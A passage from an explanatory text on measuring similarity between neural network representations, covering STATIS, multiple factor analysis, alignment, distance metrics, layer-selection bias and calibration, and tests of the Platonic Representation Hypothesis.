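A third summary measures how well each block agrees with a weighted average of them all. The average comes from STATIS, a method that Escoufier and other French statisticians developed for sets of tables describing the same items. Josse and Holmes illustrate it with seven panels of 29 judges. Each panel scored six chocolates on 14 qualities, such as bitterness and crunchiness, and the judges' average scores form one block per panel. The method has six steps:

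1. Compute each panel's Gram matrix and divide it by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Panels that spread their scores more widely then count no more than the others.
2. Compute the RV matrix. The lowest coefficient is 0.983, between panels 4 and 5, and the highest is 0.999, between panels 6 and 7. The average is 0.993.
3. Find the eigenvector that belongs to the largest eigenvalue, and use its entries as weights. Here the largest eigenvalue is 6.96 out of a possible 7, which is a share of 99.4%. The weights are almost equal. If we scale them to add up to one, they range from 0.1425 to 0.1433.
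4. Multiply each panel's normalised Gram matrix by its weight and add up the results. The sum is the compromise.
5. Draw a map of the panels. Each panel's coordinates are its entries in the first two eigenvectors of the RV matrix, multiplied by the square roots of the eigenvalues. The seven panels lie very close together.
6. Draw a map of the chocolates in the same way, from the eigenvectors of the compromise. Chocolate 3 stands apart from the other five.

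The weights in step 3 make the compromise as similar as possible to all the blocks at once. If R is the RV matrix and γ is a list of weights, the inner product between the weighted average and block i is entry i of Rγ, and the squares of these inner products add up to γᵀR²γ. Among all lists of weights whose squares add up to one, the leading eigenvector of R makes γᵀR²γ largest. Its entries can all be chosen to be positive or zero because no RV coefficient is negative. Debiased coefficients can be negative, so using them may give some blocks negative weights.

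*The duality diagram in data analysis* (2012) suggests using the RV coefficient to measure how far each block is from the compromise. This coefficient equals the block's weight times the square root of the largest eigenvalue, so it requires no further calculation on the data. For the chocolates, it ranges from 0.994 for panel 1 to 0.9998 for panel 7. The average of the squared coefficients is exactly the first-eigenvalue share, so the squared coefficients break this second summary down by block.

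Each block is part of the compromise, which raises its RV with the compromise. With three entirely unrelated blocks and equal weights, each block would still have an RV of 0.58 with the compromise. With ten blocks, the RV would be 0.32. Comparing each block with a compromise built only from the other blocks avoids this increase.

The chocolate scores are so high partly because each block is an average over 29 people, which cancels out much of their individual disagreement. Chocolate 3, the unusual one, also raises the scores. If the panels had agreed only that it was different, a sixth of all shuffles would still match it with itself and score about as high as the real data, so very small p-values would be rare. Josse and Holmes found all the coefficients highly significant, which suggests that the panels agreed about the other five chocolates too.

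### Whose view the compromise reflects

Lavit, Escoufier and colleagues (1994), in *The ACT (STATIS method)*, explain that the compromise gives less weight to outliers and reflects how most blocks arrange the items. In one of their examples, students each rate the same professors on several criteria. The compromise represents the majority's opinion, and a student who rates the professors very differently has little influence on it.

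The effect can be extreme when the blocks form separate groups. If six of ten models match one another perfectly, and the other four match one another but have nothing in common with the six, the leading eigenvector gives the four a weight of zero, so the compromise is identical to the geometry of the six. Ignoring outliers may be sensible when they are careless tasters, but an outlying neural network may be the most accurate in the set. A researcher should therefore look at the map of blocks before treating the compromise as what the networks have in common.

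Lavit and colleagues also trace disagreements back to individual items. The squared distance between two Gram matrices is a sum over all pairs of items, so adding up the terms in one item's row gives that item's contribution. In their example, this shows which professors the students disagree about. With neural networks, it would show which sentences or images two models place differently. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) instead aligns the representations of many models in one space, then measures agreement separately for each input.

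### Multiple factor analysis and the Lg coefficient

STATIS gives every Gram matrix the same overall size. Multiple factor analysis, which Brigitte Escofier and Jérôme Pagès developed around 1980, instead makes the strongest direction in every block equally strong. Abdi, Williams and Valentin (2013), in *Multiple factor analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. Run a principal component analysis on each block and record its first singular value, which is the square root of the Gram matrix's largest eigenvalue.
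2. Divide all the entries of the block by that value.
3. Put the rescaled blocks side by side in one wide table, with one row per item.
4. Run a principal component analysis on the wide table.

The Gram matrix of the wide table is the sum of the Gram matrices of the rescaled blocks, so multiple factor analysis also produces a compromise. But each block's weight depends only on its own largest eigenvalue, so a block that differs from most of the others doesn't get less weight for it.

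The corresponding measure of similarity between two blocks is the Lg coefficient:

Lg = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (λ₁μ₁)

Lg has the same numerator as the RV coefficient, and λ₁ and μ₁ are the largest eigenvalues of K and L. The Lg of a block with itself is the sum of its squared eigenvalues divided by the square of the largest. This is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and it equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance. Dividing the Lg between two blocks by the square root of the product of each block's Lg with itself gives the RV coefficient.

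The two coefficients differ most when one block contains everything in the other and much more. Suppose X has two uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and Y has the same two plus 18 others of the same variance. The RV coefficient is 0.32, because most of Y has no counterpart in X. The Lg coefficient is 2, the same as for X with itself, because both of X's directions are present in Y at full strength. Josse and Holmes report that Pagès recommends using both coefficients, since Lg mainly reflects what two blocks share and RV also reflects what they don't.

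An Lg of 2 is hard to interpret without the self-scores, because the coefficient has no fixed maximum. Chance alone can also produce an Lg above 2. Two unrelated blocks with 20 equal directions each, measured on 101 inputs, have an average Lg of 4 and an average RV of 0.20 over all shuffles.

Josse and Holmes applied multiple factor analysis to the 43 brain tumours discussed earlier, whose gene-activity and DNA blocks had an RV of 0.34. The self-scores were 1.09 for gene activity and 2.50 for DNA, so one direction dominates the gene-activity block and several are important in the DNA block. The strongest direction in the compromise was close to the leading direction of both blocks, and it separated glioblastomas, an aggressive type, from lower-grade tumours. The second direction came mainly from the DNA block and separated one lower-grade type, the oligodendrogliomas, from the others. This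 separation was not visible in the gene-activity data. The RV of 0.34 therefore reflects both the blocks' close agreement on the first separation and their lack of agreement on the second.

Rescaling a whole block leaves any dominant direction within it just as dominant. In the earlier example, where one direction holds half the variance and 100 others share the rest, the self-score is 1.01 before and after rescaling. A value this close to 1 indicates that any RV coefficient involving the block mostly reflects a single direction.

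### What pairwise scores cannot show

An RV matrix describes only pairs, and three networks can be similar in pairs without sharing a direction common to all three. The smallest example needs four units, a, b, c and d, whose activations are 1 or −1 on eight inputs. Each unit's activations average zero, and no two units are correlated. We can combine them into two sets of three blocks, with two units per block.

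| Summary | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} |
|---|---|---|
| RV of every pair | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Multi-set RV | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First-eigenvalue share | 67% | 67% |
| Each block's RV with the compromise | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| How the compromise divides its variance | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

In both sets, each pair of blocks shares one unit. In the first set, each pair shares a different unit, and no unit appears in all three blocks. In the second set, every pair shares unit *a*. The two RV matrices are identical, so no summary of them can distinguish the two sets. Debiasing changes every 0.50 to 0.30 in both sets, so the matrices remain identical.

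The compromise keeps the information that the RV matrix loses, because it still has a row and a column for every input. The weights are all equal in both sets. In the first set, a, b and c are each in two of the three blocks, so each has a third of the variance. In the second, a is in all three blocks and has half the variance, while b, c and d are in one block each.

A few blocks with a lot of variance along one direction could produce a large eigenvalue in the compromise, so a large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the blocks share a common direction. Abdi and colleagues calculate how much each block contributes to each direction of the compromise. In the first set, {a, b} and {a, c} each contribute half the variance along direction a, and {b, c} contributes none. In the second set, all the blocks contribute equally to direction a.

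Even equal contributions can mislead when several eigenvalues are equal. In the first set, the three directions are tied, so a program may return any three perpendicular mixtures of them. One such mixture is a + b + c, to which all three blocks contribute equally although none contains it in full. A more direct check is how much of a direction's variance can be reproduced by a weighted sum of each block's units. In the second set, every block reproduces a perfectly. In the first, even the best direction has only two thirds of its variance reproducible from every block.

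*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies this direction-by-direction approach to 162 vision models. It describes each model by 50 dimensions and gives each dimension a universality score, which measures how consistently it recurs across the other models. The study found that the models share a set of dimensions that people can interpret. A pairwise average could not have shown this, because it mixes dimensions that recur everywhere with those that recur in only a few models.

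### Aligning every network to one reference

Some researchers average the activations themselves instead of the Gram matrices. Generalised Procrustes analysis, which John Gower published in 1975, rotates every block to fit the average of all the blocks, recalculates the average, and repeats until the average barely changes. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) discusses this method in connection with a small experiment on five models of different design. The experiment tested whether a common space, built from activations without task labels, contains enough information to decide which model should handle an input.

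*Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) explains why a common reference is useful when there are three or more models. Aligning ten models in pairs takes 45 alignments, and translating from model A to model C directly may give a different result from going through model B. With a common reference, each model needs only one map, and any two models have only one translation between them.

Models can have a common space without sharing everything in it. In the example of {a, b} and {a, c} again, Procrustes alignment matches a with a, then matches b with c because they are the only directions left. The average therefore has two directions: a, with two thirds of the variance, and an equal mixture of b and c, with one third. Neither network contains that mixture in full, and b and c are uncorrelated. The STATIS compromise keeps b and c as separate directions, each with a quarter of the variance.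 A researcher who finds a shared axis by alignment should therefore check how well each network's activations fit it, preferably on inputs not used in the alignment.

### When one model supplies most of the blocks

Every block counts separately in the RV matrix, even when many of them come from the same network. Neighbouring layers in a network are often very similar, so including all of them can make agreement look much wider than it is.

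Suppose a study includes ten nearly identical layers from one model and one layer from each of two others. The RV is about 1 between any two of the ten layers and 0.2 between layers from different models. Of the 66 pairs of layers, 45 are within the first model. The table compares the full set of layers with a set that has one layer per model.

| Summary | All 12 blocks | One block per model |
|---|---|---|
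| Multi-set RV | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| First-eigenvalue share | 84% | 47% |
| Lowest possible share | 8% | 33% |
| First model's share of the weights | 96% | 33% |

No two models agree at more than 0.2, even though the left-hand column suggests strong agreement. The compromise is almost entirely the first model's geometry. That model's layers have an RV above 0.99 with the compromise, while the other two models have an RV of 0.22. Those two are no less typical than the first, although they look like outliers. STATIS finds the majority among blocks, not models, and the first model supplied ten of the twelve blocks.

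Removing duplicate layers is not always enough. Ten fine-tuned versions of one base model would have the same effect as ten layers of one model, even though each version counts as a separate model. Grouping the versions by base model would be fairer for testing whether independently trained networks agree.

The simplest remedy is to use one block per model, which requires choosing a layer from each. Choosing the layer that gives the highest score introduces its own bias. A rule fixed in advance, such as using the layer halfway through each network, avoids that bias but may miss the layers that correspond best.

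A second remedy is to keep all the layers but average only the coefficients between different models. Each pair of models first gets its own average over all pairs of layers, and the study's score is the average of these averages, which is 0.2 in the example. Without the first step, a pair of models with 80 layers each would count 100 times as much as a pair with eight layers each.

The third is to weight the layers so that each model counts equally. A researcher can average the normalised Gram matrices within each model and then apply STATIS to the averages. In the example, the ten layers are so similar that their average is almost the same as any one of them, and the results match the right-hand column of the table.

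The second and third remedies can give very different answers when a model's layers differ. Imagine two models that each have one layer containing only unit a and another containing only unit b. Averaging the coefficients gives 0.5, because two of the four pairs of layers match perfectly and the other two have nothing in common. Averaging the Gram matrices first gives an RV of 1, because both models contain a and b in equal amounts. In general, the second figure is the average RV between the models divided by

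√(average RV within model 1 × average RV within model 2)

where the averages within a model include each layer paired with itself. The first figure shows how similar a typical pair of layers is, and the second shows whether the two models have similar geometry when all their layers are taken together. The second ignores where in the network that geometry occurs.

### Turning scores into distances

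With thousands of networks, sorting them into groups is more useful than computing a single number. Many clustering methods need a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. One minus the RV coefficient doesn't always satisfy this inequality.

Three small blocks, {a}, {a, b} and {b}, show the problem. The RV between {a, b} and each of the other two is 0.707. Subtracting from 1 gives a distance of 0.293 for each step, or 0.586 in total. But {a} and {b} have an RV of 0, so the direct distance between them is 1. A clustering program could group both with {a, b} because each is close to it, although {a} and {b} have nothing in common.

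Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* by using the angle whose cosine is the RV coefficient. This angle is a true distance. In the example, the two steps are 45° each and the direct distance is 90°, so the triangle inequality holds. STATIS also has a true distance, √(2 − 2RV), which is the ordinary distance between two normalised Gram matrices and which Lavit and colleagues use to compare blocks. All these versions rank pairs of networks by similarity in the same order, but they can give different clusters if the clustering method adds or averages distances.

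Williams and colleagues' shape metrics extend the idea to measures that first align two networks. The researcher chooses which transformations to ignore, such as reordering the units or rotating the activations, finds the one that best aligns the networks, and measures the remaining distance. The transformations must preserve distances within a network, and it must be possible to undo them and apply them in sequence.

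Those conditions guarantee the triangle inequality. If one rotation fits C to B and another fits B to A, applying both is one permitted way to fit C to A. The difference this leaves is at most the sum of the other two differences, and the best rotation leaves no more than that. When the researcher ignores rotations and overall scale, the distance is the angle whose cosine is the Procrustes similarity. Harvey and colleagues later showed how to calculate it for networks of different widths without first padding the narrower one or reducing the wider one.

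Williams and colleagues checked how often a score that isn't a true distance violates the triangle inequality. They compared 48 regions of the mouse brain with one another, and did the same for 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of 423,624 network designs. With 1 minus the Procrustes similarity as the distance, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions violated the inequality, as did 10,128 of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs for the classifiers' first layer. Violations were more common among the classifiers because many of them were very similar, and 1 minus the similarity differs most from the angle when networks are similar. The choice of distance also changed the tree that a standard clustering method produced for the brain regions, and the two trees were about 85% similar.

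True distances also allow each network to be placed as a point in ordinary space. With about 20 coordinates per network, 95% of the distances between points were within about 5% of the original distances for the brain regions and within 10% for the classifiers. With only two coordinates, the distances were severely distorted. The two-dimensional map of blocks that STATIS produces can be just as misleading when there are many blocks and the first two eigenvalues make up only a small part of the total.

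The coordinates can serve as input to other statistical methods. Williams and colleagues used them to predict the classifiers' accuracy on test images, and even the first layer's coordinates gave moderately good predictions. That layer has the same design in all 2,000 networks, so differences in it could only have arisen through training. Networks that were close together at one layer also tended to be close at the others.

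For image networks, the result depends on what counts as a row. A convolutional layer produces a separate vector of activations for each position in the image. If these vectors are joined into one long row per image, a rotation can mix positions, so a network whose spatial pattern has been scrambled can seem identical to the original. Giving each position its own row prevents this, takes much less computation and needs fewer images. In one test, the distance based on long rows was still rising with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while the distance based on one row per position settled sooner.

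As the number of images grows, chance agreement disappears, so the RV coefficient falls and the distance rises. Taking the angle does not remove the bias from chance agreement. The two layers of pure noise that scored 0.80 earlier would be 37° apart, although layers with no linear association should be 90° apart. Wide, unrelated networks could therefore form a tight cluster even though every distance satisfied the triangle inequality.

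## What happens when the best-matching layers are picked from many?

Comparing every layer of a 12-layer network with every layer of a 24-layer network gives 288 RV coefficients. Researchers usually draw these scores as a heatmap, with a row for each layer of the first network and a column for each layer of the second. Many then report only the highest score. Doing so tends to overstate how well the networks agree, and by more for some models than for others.

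### How to read a layer heatmap

If two networks have the same design, a bright diagonal means that their layers match best at the same depth. If one network is deeper than the other, the bright line has a different slope. Kornblith and colleagues compared image classifiers of different depths and found that the extra layers of a deeper network fitted in between the layers of the shallower one.

A bright square on the heatmap's diagonal means that a run of consecutive layers has nearly the same geometry. Kornblith and colleagues repeated a classifier's layers two, four or eight times to see what happens when a network is too deep. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but the eightfold version reached only 91.3%, and more than half of its layers looked very similar to the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, its accuracy stopped improving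 less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added little. The heatmap alone could not have shown this, because a few unusual images can produce a similar square, as they did in very wide and deep ResNets.

Residual connections also make neighbouring layers look alike, because each block adds what it computes to its input. Suppose the first block's input is x, and each block adds new directions that are uncorrelated with everything before, with a tenth of the variance of x and the same effective dimension. The RV coefficient between x and the first block's output is 1/√1.01, or 0.995. After ten blocks, half the variance is new, yet the coefficient with x is still 1/√1.1, or 0.95. High coefficients between neighbouring layers are therefore weak evidence that the blocks do nothing.

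The score also depends on where in a block the researcher records the activations. In a ResNet, Kornblith and colleagues saw a grid pattern because block outputs resembled one another but activations inside blocks did not. Transformer encoders showed a checkerboard pattern when the researchers recorded each sublayer's result before the network added it to the sublayer's input. Attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, resembled one another, and so did feed-forward sublayers.

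A whole row or column of the heatmap can be bright just because that layer has a high effective dimension, which gives it a high null value with every other layer. It's therefore best to draw the heatmap with debiased scores.

### Finding the same layer in another network

In the layer-matching test described earlier, Kornblith and colleagues checked how often each measure matched a layer to the same layer in separately trained copies of an image classifier. Excluding the output layer leaves nine candidates, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

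| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Linear regression predicts one layer's activations from weighted sums of the other layer's units and measures how much of the variance this reproduces. SVCCA discards the weakest principal components before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations, but neither change helped much.

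Linear HSIC is the numerator of CKA. Without the denominator, a layer with large activations can score highly against every other layer. Dividing by the size of each layer's activations raised the accuracy from 22.2% for linear HSIC to 99.3% for CKA.

Linear CKA lost this lead on transformers, where every measure did much better than guessing among the 12 sublayers. The most reliable was CKA with an RBF kernel whose bandwidth was 0.4 times the median distance. It found the right sublayer 89.1% to 98.1% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the researchers recorded activations. All the sublayers have the same width, which may be why CCA did so much better here than on the image classifiers.

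Passing this test shows that a measure can detect something specific to each depth that recurs across training runs. It is weak evidence of how much the networks share, because the right layer only has to score higher than the others, and 0.31 against 0.30 counts as much as 0.95 against 0.30. If every layer had a distinctive effective dimension, a measure could even pass by comparing those numbers alone, without regard to the inputs.

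The test also assumes that we know which layers should match, which is reasonable only for networks of the same design. In the comparison of two Pythia models described earlier, only 12.5% of layers had their best match at the same depth. CKA may have failed to match the layers correctly, or the two models may organise their layers differently.

### Why the highest score is too high

The maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. For example, using the squares from earlier sections, suppose every layer of two unrelated networks places the same four inputs at the corners of a square in a random order. Two layers then have an RV coefficient of 1 if they pair the same inputs at opposite corners, which happens a third of the time, and 0.5 otherwise.

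| Layers in each network | Pairs of layers | Average highest RV | Average highest debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The networks differ from row to row only in their number of layers. Two models with two layers each have four layer pairs, while two models with 128 layers each have 16,384, so deeper models have more chances of a high match by luck.

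Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on this effect. They assume that a chance score exceeds its average μ by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ describes how widely chance scores vary. The argument then has three steps:

1. The probability that at least one of M pairs exceeds μ by t is at most M times as large. This is true even if the layers are related to one another.
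2. That limit stays above 1, and so says nothing, until t reaches σ√(2 ln M). Beyond this point it falls very quickly.
3. The average maximum therefore can't be far beyond this point. Working out the average gives, for two or more pairs,

average maximum ≤ μ + 3σ√(ln M)

Going from four pairs to 16,384 multiplies the second term by only 2.6. This is an upper limit, so the actual rise may be smaller. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the average maximum would be about one standard deviation above μ for four pairs and about four for 16,384. Neighbouring layers in a real network are similar, so there are fewer independent chances of a high score than there are pairs.

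Gröger and colleagues checked the effect by simulating pairs of models with between 2 and 128 layers each. They filled every layer with independent random numbers and used eight times as many units as inputs. The highest CKA was systematically higher with 128 layers than with two, even though the layers were unrelated.

The rise in such a simulation can be very small in absolute terms. With 1,024 inputs, the number used in the study of trained models, a ratio of 8 means 8,192 units per layer. The null value is then 0.89, and chance scores vary around it with a standard deviation of only about 0.0002. Picking the best of 16,384 pairs would add less than 0.001, so almost all of the spurious similarity comes from width. Selection matters much more with few inputs. With 50 inputs and a low effective dimension, the standard deviation is nearly 0.03, and picking the best of thousands of independent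 pairs could add 0.1 or more.

This simulation gives every layer the same null value, so it leaves out a second problem that real networks have. If a few layers have a much higher effective dimension than the rest, their null values are also high, so taking the maximum tends to select them even when other layers agree better.

### Calibrating the maximum

The remedy proposed by Gröger and colleagues is to put the shuffled data through the same selection as the real data:

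1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs once, and apply this one shuffle to every layer of the second network.
3. Recompute all the scores and record the new highest score, whichever pair it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima, using the same threshold, rescaling and p-value as for a single pair.

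Every layer must receive the same shuffle because layers within a network are related. Separate shuffles would break those relations and make two nearly identical layers count as two independent chances of a lucky match, which would usually set the threshold too high. When the summary is the maximum score, the procedure is the same as one Westfall and Young published in 1993 for testing many hypotheses at once. Gröger and colleagues extend it to other summaries, such as the average of the best few scores. A full comparison of two models takes a few seconds on an older graphics card.

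Correcting each pair's score separately doesn't account for picking the highest one afterwards. Each pair has a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold by luck. With 144 independent pairs, from two 12-layer models, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%. Gröger and colleagues found that scores calibrated this way still rose with the number of layers. Debiasing has the same weakness, as the last column of the squares table shows. The debiased score averages zero for one pair of unrelated layers, but the best of nine pairs averages 0.91.

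In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) adopt the calibrated maximum for every measure in their comparison of vision and language models. The calibrated maximum is a sound test of whether any pair of layers agrees more than expected by chance.

Using it to compare how much different models agree is riskier. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest observed score. In an invented example, each model has only two layer pairs to choose from, and chance scores vary so little that the threshold is practically the null value.

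| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: score (null value) | 0.40 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.05) |
| Pair 2: score (null value) | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.48 (0.45) |
| Pair 1, calibrated alone | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Pair 1 gives the real maximum in both models, and its agreement is clearly higher in the larger one. But the threshold comes from pair 2 and rises from 0.30 in the smaller model to 0.45 in the larger one, so the calibrated maximum falls.

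Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in trained models. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict the drop from the features of single models, without using any agreement between models. When they instead fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign.

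A researcher could still use the maximum by debiasing the score for every pair of layers, taking the highest debiased score, and calibrating that. The proof by Gröger and colleagues covers this procedure because it applies to any summary of the layer-by-layer scores. Layers with a high null value would lose most of their advantage before the selection. In the invented example, the threshold would be close to zero for both models, and the larger model would score higher.

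### Avoiding the search

The simplest alternative is to match layers by relative depth. A researcher would compare layer 6 of a 12-layer network with layer 20 of a 40-layer network, because both are halfway through. If the researcher chooses the depth before seeing any scores, there is no selection to correct for, and the ordinary calibration for a single pair is enough. However, this method misses real matches between layers at different relative depths. A low score halfway through might mean only that one network reaches the same geometry earlier. Averaging over several relative depths makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it also mixes good matches with bad ones.

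A researcher who wants to find the best-matching pair of layers can choose it on one set of inputs and score it on another. For example, they could use 1,000 sentences to find the pair with the highest debiased CKA, then report that pair's score on 1,000 different sentences. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so selection no longer inflates the result. This also helps when the networks really are similar. Shuffling can be used to estimate how high the maximum would be without any relation, but not how much of an observed 0.60 came from choosing the luckiest of several genuine matches.

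Splitting the inputs leaves fewer for choosing the layer pair and fewer for scoring it. The pair that scores highest on the first set may not be the best pair overall, so its score on the second set is often a little below the best achievable score. Sentences from the same document should all go into the same set, or part of a pair's chance advantage on the first set will carry over to the second. Splitting also doesn't remove problems that occur in both sets, such as a dominant direction caused by the first token of every text.

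### Fusing the layers

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers of each network into one matrix before comparing the networks. Their method, alternating diffusion, comes from research on combining recordings of the same events by different sensors. It describes a random walk from input to input, in which each step follows the similarities in a different layer:

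1. Choose a set of layers from each network and compute their centred Gram matrices.
2. Multiply each matrix by the largest factor that keeps all its entries between −1/n and 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, then add 1/n to every entry. No entry is now negative and every row sums to 1, so a row can serve as the probabilities of moving from one input to any other.
3. Multiply together the matrices from one network. The product gives the probabilities of ending at each input after one step per layer.
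4. Compare the products from the two networks using the CKA formula (AD-CKA) or distance correlation (AD-DistCorr).

With one layer per network, AD-CKA is ordinary CKA, because centring removes the added 1/n and the scaling factor doesn't affect CKA. With several layers, the added constants also disappear, because the rows and columns of a centred Gram matrix sum to zero. Apart from an overall factor, AD-CKA therefore multiplies the centred Gram matrices, whereas STATIS adds them.

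Multiplying keeps only what all the chosen layers have in common. If one layer contains the uncorrelated units a and b and another contains a and c, their product contains only a, while their average contains all three. Multiplying also widens the gap between strong and weak directions. If the same two directions have variances of 9 and 1 in each of five layers, their ratio in the product is 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. The fused score may then depend almost entirely on one direction. Khandait and Gerken use at most eight layers, because longer products come so close to a uniform matrix that rounding errors obscure the remaining signal.

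The theory behind alternating diffusion assumes that the layers are separate noisy views of common content, with noise that is independent across layers once that content is fixed. Layers in a network don't satisfy this, since each one is computed from the one before. Khandait and Gerken call the assumption an idealisation, and for some tests they use spaced-apart layers. The original theory also assumes steps between near neighbours. In their method each step is close to uniform over all the inputs, but they note that the theory's proofs don't depend on short steps.

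They tested the method on the ReSi benchmark. One of its tests takes ten copies of a model that differ only in their random seed and uses rank correlation to measure how well the similarity scores of the 45 pairs track differences in accuracy, with 1 being perfect. The table gives results for language models on SST-2 (judging sentiment) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and for image classifiers on ImageNet100.

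| Model and task | Ordinary CKA | AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2, SST-2 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| VGG11, ImageNet100 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet100 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The scores for BERT and SmolLM2 on SST-2 were the highest of any measure in the benchmark, but SmolLM2's lead over the next best was only 0.01. Each correlation is based on ten models, so a gap that small isn't meaningful. On MNLI, fusing the layers made the results worse.

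Fusion still requires choosing layers. For BERT, Khandait and Gerken fused layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 to track accuracy, but only layers 11 and 12 to track differences in the models' outputs. They report that the best choice depended on the test, so some of the gains on ReSi may come from picking layers that suited each test.

A second benchmark avoids this objection because all eight layers of every model were fused. It contains 100 BERT models with different random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning, and it tests how well a similarity measure tracks differences in their accuracy on unusually difficult sentences. AD-CKA's rank correlation with these differences was 0.41 for sentences with antonyms and 0.20 for sentences that require numerical reasoning, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for ordinary CKA averaged over the layers. This is better evidence that fused layers carry information that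 single layers miss, though even a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

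## What have these coefficients found in trained networks?

Machine-learning studies usually call the RV coefficient CKA. Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019), in *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*, kept the statisticians' name and used the modified version, which leaves out each input's comparison with itself. They studied speech-recognition networks of a single design, with nine convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Some were trained to recognise the sounds of English and others the sounds of Dutch. The researchers ran the same hour of English speech from 60 speakers through every network and kept a subset of the activations, 23,582 values per unit.

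Layers at about the same depth in the English and Dutch networks were considerably similar. The networks differed most in the second fully connected layer.

Another network offered a way to check the coefficients, because its training suggested which network its early layers should resemble. It started with the weights of a Dutch network and was then trained on English, while the researchers froze its layers one by one from the bottom up. Its early layers had little time to change, and they resembled the Dutch network more than the English one. This network also recognised speech better than networks trained with only the freezing or only the borrowed weights. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the advantage came from the second fully connected layer, where it differed most from the others. The coefficients alone can't confirm this, since a large difference in a layer doesn't necessarily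 improve recognition.

The researchers also left the early layers of some networks at their random starting values and trained only the rest. With four random layers, the first trained layer vaguely resembled layers two to six of a normal network, while the later ones still matched their usual counterparts. The researchers had expected the trained layers to split the random layers' usual work evenly. They suggest that the required outputs constrain the last layers, much as the inputs constrain the first. When only the fully connected layers were trained, they resembled no layer of the normal network, but the network could still do the task to some extent.

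Differences in the null value matter less here because all these networks had the same widths and processed the same speech. They matter much more in studies of whether larger models are more alike.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when they train on different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene. The hypothesis predicts that as a vision model and a language model improve, their representations will arrange scenes in increasingly similar ways.

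Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this:

- Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer options.
- Larger models can get closer to the best possible representation, if there is one.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which each image or caption identifies exactly one event. The models in the proof learn which observations tend to occur together. With enough data, the inner product between two observations approaches a constant plus their pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. This quantity is the same for images and captions, so the image and caption models' Gram matrices differ only by a constant. Centring removes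 the constant, so their RV coefficient would be exactly 1.

Huh and colleagues compared trained models mainly by neighbour overlap rather than RV coefficients. Neighbour overlap considers only each input's nearest neighbours. In one experiment, they compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of the 19 image-classification tasks were also more similar to one another.

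The main experiment compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with several kinds of vision model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it tended to agree with the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, which means that on average 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

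"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that CKA, tried first, showed only "a very weak trend" of alignment, even among models of the same kind. The paper considers CKA too strict because it also counts how models place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Restricting CKA to pairs of inputs that were neighbours in both models made the trend clearer as the neighbourhoods got smaller. The paper discloses this choice, but its main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, a measure adopted after CKA had given a weaker result. The theory predicts agreement across the whole Gram matrix, which neighbour overlap doesn't test.

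### The same comparison after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the vision–language comparison with 1,024 image–caption pairs from the same collection. They paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, giving 204 model pairs. The representations ranged in width from about 200 to 8,200 units, or 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. Two layers of pure noise would have a null value of about 0.16 at the narrow end and 0.89 at the wide end.

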